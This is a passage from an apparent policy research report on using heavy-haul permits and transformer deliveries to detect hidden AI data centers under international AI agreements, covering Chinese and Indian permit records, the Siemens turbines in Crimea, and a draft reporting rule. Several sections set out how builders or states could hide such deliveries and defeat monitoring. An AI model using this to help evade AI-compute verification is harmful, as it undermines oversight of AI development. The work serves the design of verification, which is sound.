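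A two-page letter on Beijing's government services website is the best example of what an entry might contain. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's *Administrative License Decision* (2021) allowed a logistics company to move a water-quality monitoring boat. It names the carrier and the cargo, and gives the total weight (35 tonnes), the number of vehicles (four), the height, length and width, and the dates. It also lists every road on the route, from the Jingmi canal to the dock at Sanjiadian Reservoir.

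The letter gives a more exact destination than the Texas records, which often gave only a city. If a transformer permit were equally detailed, its listed route would probably end at the substation or the road beside it. As in the US, though, the letter names the carrier but not the customer.

Its dates show how little warning publication would give. The company applied on March 1, the commission signed the letter on Friday, March 5, and the company could travel from March 8 to 10. The deadline of seven working days after the decision would have fallen on March 16, so the commission could have posted the permit on time but six days after the last day of travel.

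One letter cannot show what happens with transformers. This one covers a load far below 100 tonnes on city streets, where different rules apply. It may also be a sample the city put online to show applicants what a decision looks like.

Four searches in Chinese found no published permit for a transformer. Searching for the Chinese term for an over-limit vehicle also brings up fines, because the same term covers illegally overloaded trucks. For example, the transport bureau of Guangde, a city in Anhui province, posted a combined list of licenses and penalties for March 2021 that begins with a company it had fined for driving an overweight truck (Guangde's transport bureau, 2021).

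The searches are weak evidence that no such permits are online. An agency might post only the carrier's name and a permit number, which a search for "transformer" would miss. Many licenses are in databases that search engines do not index, and some Chinese government websites block visitors from abroad. Agencies may also withhold permits for grid equipment as state or trade secrets. To settle the question, one could start with the transport departments of the provinces where the big factories are, and search by number and date for permits for loads over 100 tonnes.

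Some moves would stay out of public view in any case. The transport ministry's rules apply only loosely to secret cargo for the military or defense research, and other state rules can override them. Officials might treat a transformer for a military computing center as secret cargo, even though transformers themselves aren't secret.

### India: a promise to publish

India also expects very large AI data centers, including one Google plans at Visakhapatnam on the east coast. The national road ministry has an online procedure for permitting single heavy loads on modular hydraulic trailers, the kind that carry transformers. It covers national highways, so the last few miles to a substation may need permission from another authority.

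India's Ministry of Road Transport & Highways gives outsiders the most promising lead in a 2021 circular to road officials, *Online permission for single unit ODC/OWC consignment*, which covers over-dimensional (ODC) and overweight (OWC) consignments. The ministry wrote that "this permission will be uploaded to Ministry's website for use of all concerned." This may mean that the ministry posts each permission, in which case India would publish more than most American states. It may also mean a general permission that covers many trips, from which readers could learn nothing about a particular transformer. The procedure may have changed since then, because the ministry's list of circulars includes another on the subject from June 2024, for trailer types numbered HT-1 to HT-13.

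India's Right to Information Act requires public authorities to publish details of those who receive permits from them, without waiting for a request. Citizens can ask for other permit information and should get an answer within 30 days, although the Act has exemptions for security and commercial confidence. A foreign researcher would need an Indian citizen to make the request, much as a researcher from outside Virginia needs a Virginian to request records there.

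The rules for crossing bridges would make a move easy to recognize. The ministry's 2020 circular limits the vehicle to 5 kilometers per hour on a bridge and forbids braking. The load must stay within 300 millimeters of the center of the road and cannot cross in winds above 40 kilometers per hour. Someone must inspect the bridge for damage before and after each crossing. A long bridge could therefore be a good place to watch for transformers, even without access to the permits.

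Even a complete archive of Indian permits may leave out some transformer moves. One reason the ministry gave for issuing *Guidelines for movement of Over Dimension/Over Weight Consignment (OD/OWC) on National Highways* (2014) was that such loads were "otherwise moving illegally without proper permissions." The online system may have reduced the problem since then.

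## Could a builder avoid leaving a trail, and could an agreement strengthen it?

A carrier that moves a transformer without a permit, as India's road ministry said some did, leaves no permit file, but its convoy is as heavy and slow as a legal one. A builder can keep paperwork from outsiders fairly easily, but hiding the load takes a different kind of transformer, a different kind of site, or a lot of extra work.

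### Hiding the file and hiding the convoy

Very heavy loads have few possible routes. Crane Briefing's *Edwards hauls transformer from Belgium to backroads of Ohio* describes how the carrier Edwards tried to move a 562,179-pound transformer from a barge landing in Marietta, Ohio, to a plant. Edwards proposed every highway route it could think of, but the state rejected them all because the roads and bridges could not take the load. The company eventually found a route that combined road and rail. A builder who wanted a discreet route for the same load would have had no more choice.

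The permit record is much easier to control. A permit office can withhold it, release it a year late, or accept "electrical equipment" as a description of the load, but people can still see the load from the roadside.

How much a builder can hide depends on who the builder is. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that technology companies use secrecy agreements with local governments to keep residents from learning who is building near them. Residents have complained about this in dozens of places, including Mason County, Kentucky. Such an agreement can keep a customer's name out of county meetings, but it does not exempt the company from the state's bridge review or give the company power over the police, neighboring counties or people with cameras.

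A government can classify the permit or not issue one, and it can close the road at night. It may also own the railroad, the utility and even the transformer factory. But it still cannot get 200 tons over a weak bridge without sending a crew to strengthen it. So if a government is the suspect, an empty permit register is almost worthless as evidence that nothing moved, but a satellite image of a temporary bridge is still just as useful.

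### What it costs to be less visible

**Lighter transformers** are the most obvious way to attract less attention. The 300-megawatt data center in the earlier example needs 316 MVA of capacity, which eight 40 MVA units could provide, with a ninth as a spare. Each would weigh about 54 tons for transport, or roughly 170,000 to 240,000 pounds with its trailer. That is under the usual superload threshold in Texas, so the permits there would probably be among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones instead of about a thousand super-heavy ones. But the builder would have to pay for nine foundations and nine sets of switches, and the larger substation would be easier to see from above.

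Engineers have also built high-capacity transformers that are easier to move. DHS S&T's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* describes a mobile spare that the US Department of Homeland Security developed for emergencies. In a drill in March 2012, a team set out to move three of them 900 miles from St. Louis and have them running in less than a week, according to T&D World's *Ready to Roll*. Each was a single-phase 200 MVA unit, so the set could handle 600 MVA, and at least two traveled on conventional lowboy trailers. However, they lowered the voltage only from 345 kV to 138 kV, so a data center would need more transformers to reach the voltages it uses on site.

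Mobile transformers generally lose more energy and cost more than conventional ones, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Mobile Transformer and Substation Report*. Utilities accept this because they can deploy one in 12 to 24 hours. A data center using one would pay for the lost energy around the clock for years.

Small transformers can also leave a trail in customs records. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* used US customs data to find at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers to an affiliate of Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The shipments totaled 2,218 tonnes in 1,069 packages, an average of about 2.3 US tons per package, so ordinary trucks could have carried most of them and a search for superloads would have missed them. The affiliate's name was in the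 import records, although the affiliate could have asked customs to withhold it.

**Assembly on site** avoids the single heavy load. Hitachi built a 250 MVA substation transformer this way in 1989 and a 1,000 MVA one in 2000. *Innovative technology of site assembly transformer* (2026) presents a newer version for mountainous and suburban substations that a standard transformer cannot reach because of weak bridges or narrow roads. So the method is well established, and a company that uses it may not be trying to hide anything.

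CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, says the crew has to recreate the factory's clean, dry conditions on site, in an existing building or a large tent. Final testing varies, and some manufacturers do the full tests in the factory before taking the transformer apart. A monitor would have no heavy-haul convoy to spot but might see the tent, the crane and a specialist crew that stays for weeks.

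**Storage before final delivery** makes it hard to trace a transformer from the factory or port to its site. A two-year-old import record is little help in working out where the transformer will go next. But the owner has to pay for an expensive machine while it sits idle, keep moisture out of it, and arrange a second heavy move. That move needs its own permit and convoy, and it ends at the site.

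**Private or waterside access** can shorten the public road leg to almost nothing, but it limits the builder to sites near a dock or a railroad. A new dock or rail spur takes months to build in plain view. An existing port has workers and cameras, and the ships that use it broadcast their positions.

### The Siemens turbines in Crimea

The best-documented secret delivery of heavy power equipment involved gas turbines. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned supplying energy technology to the peninsula. Russia wanted two new 470-megawatt power plants there. In 2015 the Russian state company Technopromexport bought four turbines from a joint venture controlled by the German manufacturer Siemens, officially for a plant at Taman in Russia, across the strait from Crimea.

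The paperwork looked odd early on. Euromaidan Press' *Powering the Anschluss* points out that the order called for 235-megawatt turbines, exactly half the capacity of each Crimean plant, and that the plans for Taman did not need four of them. When the tender to build the Taman plant closed without a bid in July 2016, the turbines were ready but the plant they were officially meant for did not exist.

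The table shows how the delivery became known in summer 2017. It draws on that account, Euromaidan Press' *Two more Siemens turbines delivered to occupied Crimea by same company*, and Reuters' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*.

| Date in 2017 | Trace | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Technical certification request | Four turbines "made" by Technopromexport, which had no factory |
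| June 27 | Ship-tracking record | A tug docked at Sevastopol |
| June 29 | Photos and video on a local page for construction machinery | Large covered cylinders on the quay |
| June 29 | Work on a gas pipe above a street | A route for "oversized equipment" to the Simferopol plant |
| July 5 | Three people who spoke to Reuters | The turbine model, the port and the power plant |
| July 8 | Port webcam and ship-tracking record | Similar cargo at Feodosiya, brought by the same tug |
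| July 12–13 | Local reports | A night convoy toward Simferopol, with armed guards along the road |

The photographs from Sevastopol revealed the delivery two days after the tug docked and six days before the first Reuters report. Tarpaulins covered the cargo, but its shape matched a Siemens model, and Reuters' sources then confirmed what it was. The certification request used a new name, but this concealed little because another procurement document included the Siemens model name.

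Ship tracking mainly helped investigators reconstruct the route afterward. Once the webcam had shown a port and a date, they could see that only the tug Squall had left Feodosiya that day. Its earlier track led to Sevastopol and to the Russian port where it had set out. The tug was pulling a cargo pontoon, which was not listed separately in the published track. An analyst identified the pontoon by matching a photograph of it to the dock. Two Reuters reporters also saw the covered equipment at Feodosiya on July 9, according to *Russia appears to deliver more turbines to Crimea* (Reuters, 2017).

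The gas pipe is the closest parallel to the road records of an American move. A gas company had to raise it so that the load could pass underneath, so it closed half a street and told a local news site why. The work took place nine days before the second pair of turbines reached Feodosiya and two weeks before the night convoy. Armed guards could keep people away from the convoy, but the preparations had already shown where it was going.

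Officials in Crimea seem to have expected to be found out. In UNIAN's *Russia appears to deliver more turbines to Crimea*, one says "this whole story is going to come out." Siemens at first denied delivering turbines to Crimea but later said all four had been moved there illegally, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*.

The case is encouraging for monitors, but it was an easy test in one respect, because nobody had to find an unknown site. Journalists already knew about the two power plants and had spent two years asking where the turbines would come from. Successful secret deliveries also don't get written up, so we can't tell from one famous failure how often secrecy fails. The same tug and pontoon had brought five transformers to Sevastopol on May 29, a month before the turbines. A local news site apparently photographed the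 transformers arriving, but the turbines caused the scandal.

The long gap between the export and the final move helped to hide the destination. According to Euromaidan Press (2024), German prosecutors say the turbines left Hamburg for St. Petersburg between November 2015 and January 2016, about a year and a half before they turned up in Crimea. Reuters reported that the joint venture had made them in St. Petersburg, but both accounts could be true if major parts came from Germany. During the gap, an export record would have listed Russia as the destination, and the sale was legal there.

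The turbines were also discovered too late to reverse the delivery. Siemens sued to get them back and argued that removing them after installation would be difficult, if not impossible. Interfax-Ukraine's *Court once more rejects Siemens request to impound turbines supplied to Crimea* reports that Siemens lost again. Prosecutors in Hamburg charged five people in 2024, and a court there agreed in March 2025 to try two former Siemens executives (The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025)). An inspector who wants to stop a project, not just document it, needs to know about the equipment before it arrives.

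### What proposals for AI agreements say about power equipment

Several research groups have worked out how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. They focus on AI chips, and most treat electricity as supporting evidence.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. "Information from data center suppliers" appears instead in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which they consider too limited in scope or too easy to get around to rely on by themselves. In a two-sentence entry, they say that suppliers' public statements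 and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers, because data centers have many specialized components besides chips.

A transformer maker would fit that description, though its product is less specialized than most. The paper also makes the point that an attempt to defeat a weak mechanism can set off a stronger one, which applies well to heavy transport. A government that tried to hide a convoy would have to involve guards, drivers, utility crews and bridge engineers, any of whom could become a whistleblower.

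Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list "power grid analysis" among many verification methods. They estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which surveillance of the grid or of off-grid generators might detect. But they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to generate that much power covertly. They also suggest using financial intelligence to look for purchases of data center components.

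By their figures, this kind of evidence could weaken quickly. They say the computing a chip does per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that needs 130 megawatts today would need 81 megawatts a year later, which a single 100 MVA transformer could supply, and about 12 megawatts after five years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes a draft agreement and an appendix arguing that a large data center needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. Inspectors could visit any site that used an unusual amount of power, including aluminum smelters, in case someone had secretly converted one into a data center. A converted smelter would be particularly hard to detect by watching transformer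 deliveries, since it might already have all the transformers it needs.

The draft would require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, while a site that fully uses one 100 MVA transformer could run about 73,000 H100s. Transformer deliveries could therefore help reveal only the very largest sites, which Scher and colleagues already consider hard to hide.

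Koopmanschap and Barten are the most skeptical about monitoring power. Five of the eight proposals they compare include it. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. At 1 megawatt, so can supermarkets and hotels. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, and a builder who generates power off the grid can defeat it at any scale. They mention building permits and sales records as other sources of information.

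None of these four works appears to discuss transporting transformers or the permits for it. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in the eight proposals, which include the other three works, into more than 30 categories, none of which covers moving power equipment. The omission may be an oversight, or it may reflect a reasonable judgment that satellites will find the same sites with less effort.

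*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) recommends tracking the ships that would lay an underwater data center's power cable. About 60 cable-laying ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle heavy power cables. Tracking these ships should work better than watching Schnabel cars, which most transformers don't need, because an underwater site has no alternative to a cable ship.

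Teague and colleagues also say that a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building could receive its equipment "in ordinary shipments." That is probably true of the chips. But the site they have in mind would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and need 158 to 211 MVA of transformers. Unless it made its own power or took over an old industrial connection, it would have to bring in at least two or three 100 MVA units or four to six 40 MVA units, all too heavy for an ordinary truck.

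The security firm Gladstone AI predicts that waits for Chinese transformers and generators will "lengthen mysteriously" and calls this a sign that China is diverting equipment to its own projects, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Longer waits would be weak evidence of diversion at best, because waits for American and Korean transformers have lengthened too. Demand has grown faster than factory capacity.

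### What a reporting rule could contain

The draft agreement has no rule for transformers, but its rules for AI chips offer a model. Each country would register its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any, and inspectors could watch the move. A version for transformers might look like this:

| Part of the rule | What the owner would report | Reason |
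|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Any transformer of 60 MVA or more at its highest rating, and smaller ones if the site's total reaches 100 MVA | Covers the 84 MVA units planned in Virginia and groups of 40 MVA units |
| Identity | Serial number, manufacturer, capacity and voltages | Separates new capacity from spares and replacements |
| Destination | Location of the substation, its owner and the customer it will serve | Permits often leave out the exact site and usually the customer |
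| Notice | 30 days before the transformer leaves a factory, a store or an old site, and again on arrival | Gives inspectors time to ask questions or attend |
| Access | Inspectors only, under confidentiality rules | Keeps the register from attackers and competitors |

The serial number would let an inspector confirm that a particular transformer has left a site, which no permit or photograph can do. At Abilene, for example, it would have shown that the three temporary transformers had left.

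The second report, on arrival, is meant for cases like Taman, where a buyer gives a false destination or changes its mind. Under a rule that required only the planned destination, the Crimean turbines would have been recorded as legal. If the transformer traveled with a position recorder, the owner could submit the log as evidence of where it went. A dishonest owner could tamper with the log, so inspectors would still need to check some sites in person.

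The **burden on companies** is the easiest objection to answer. The carrier in the 43-mile move described earlier spent 920 hours on preparation before loading began. If the report took two hours, it would add about 0.2 percent to that time. Thirty days' notice shouldn't cause much delay either, since the wait for a large power transformer can be as long as five years, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*.

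The rule should require notice rather than approval, though. The draft agreement would require approval for every chip transfer, and the same requirement for transformers could delay repairs to the public grid. Utilities would also need to be allowed to report emergency moves afterward. Inspectors would have more work than the utilities, because they would have to sort through many reports about wind farms, factories and ordinary substations to find a few about data centers.

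**Grid security** is a more serious problem. A register of every large transformer, including spares, would be very useful to someone planning an attack. The rule can reduce the danger by leaving out the route and travel times, which inspectors don't need if they know the destination, but it has to include the destination.

Governments might accept this for a domestic regulator. They would be much more reluctant to give a rival a map of their grid, and in an agreement between the US and China, the inspectors might include citizens of the other country. As a compromise, each country could keep its own register and deposit a sealed copy that it cannot alter later. Inspectors who had a reason to visit a particular site could then ask to see only that site's entries. They would learn less about the rest of the grid, but they would also be unable to spot an unexpected cluster of deliveries elsewhere.

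Evasion is the hardest objection, because a register would omit any transformer that nobody reported. Inspectors would have to find substations in other ways and check the transformers' serial numbers against the register. Suppose a country has 1,000 large substations and three contain unreported transformers. Visiting 100 at random gives about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. If satellite images or informants narrow the list to 50 that include all three, 10 random visits give about a 50 percent chance. The rule would therefore depend on the other evidence it was supposed to strengthen.

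Careful wording could close some gaps. The rule could treat a transformer assembled on site as new from the day its parts left the factory, and it could cover old transformers that move between sites. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller data centers, but a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 14 MVA. At that level, inspectors would also receive reports about hospitals and shopping centers. Sites that generate their own power at a usable voltage would remain outside the rule at any threshold.

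Inspectors could also watch transformer factories. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the US and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty let inspectors stay at the gates of certain missile plants and weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A large power transformer would be hard to get past such a gate. But companies in the US, Europe, South Korea and China all make them, nearly always for legitimate customers, so keeping permanent inspectors at every plant would take a lot of effort and provide weak evidence. Chip factories are a better target, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips.

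A reporting rule would still make concealment riskier for a government that had signed it. An unexplained transformer beside a large building is only suspicious without such a rule, and the government can say that it belongs to a steel mill. Under the rule, a missing serial number would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest also treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation. Inspectors could then demand an explanation, and perhaps a visit, before anyone had proved what was inside the building.
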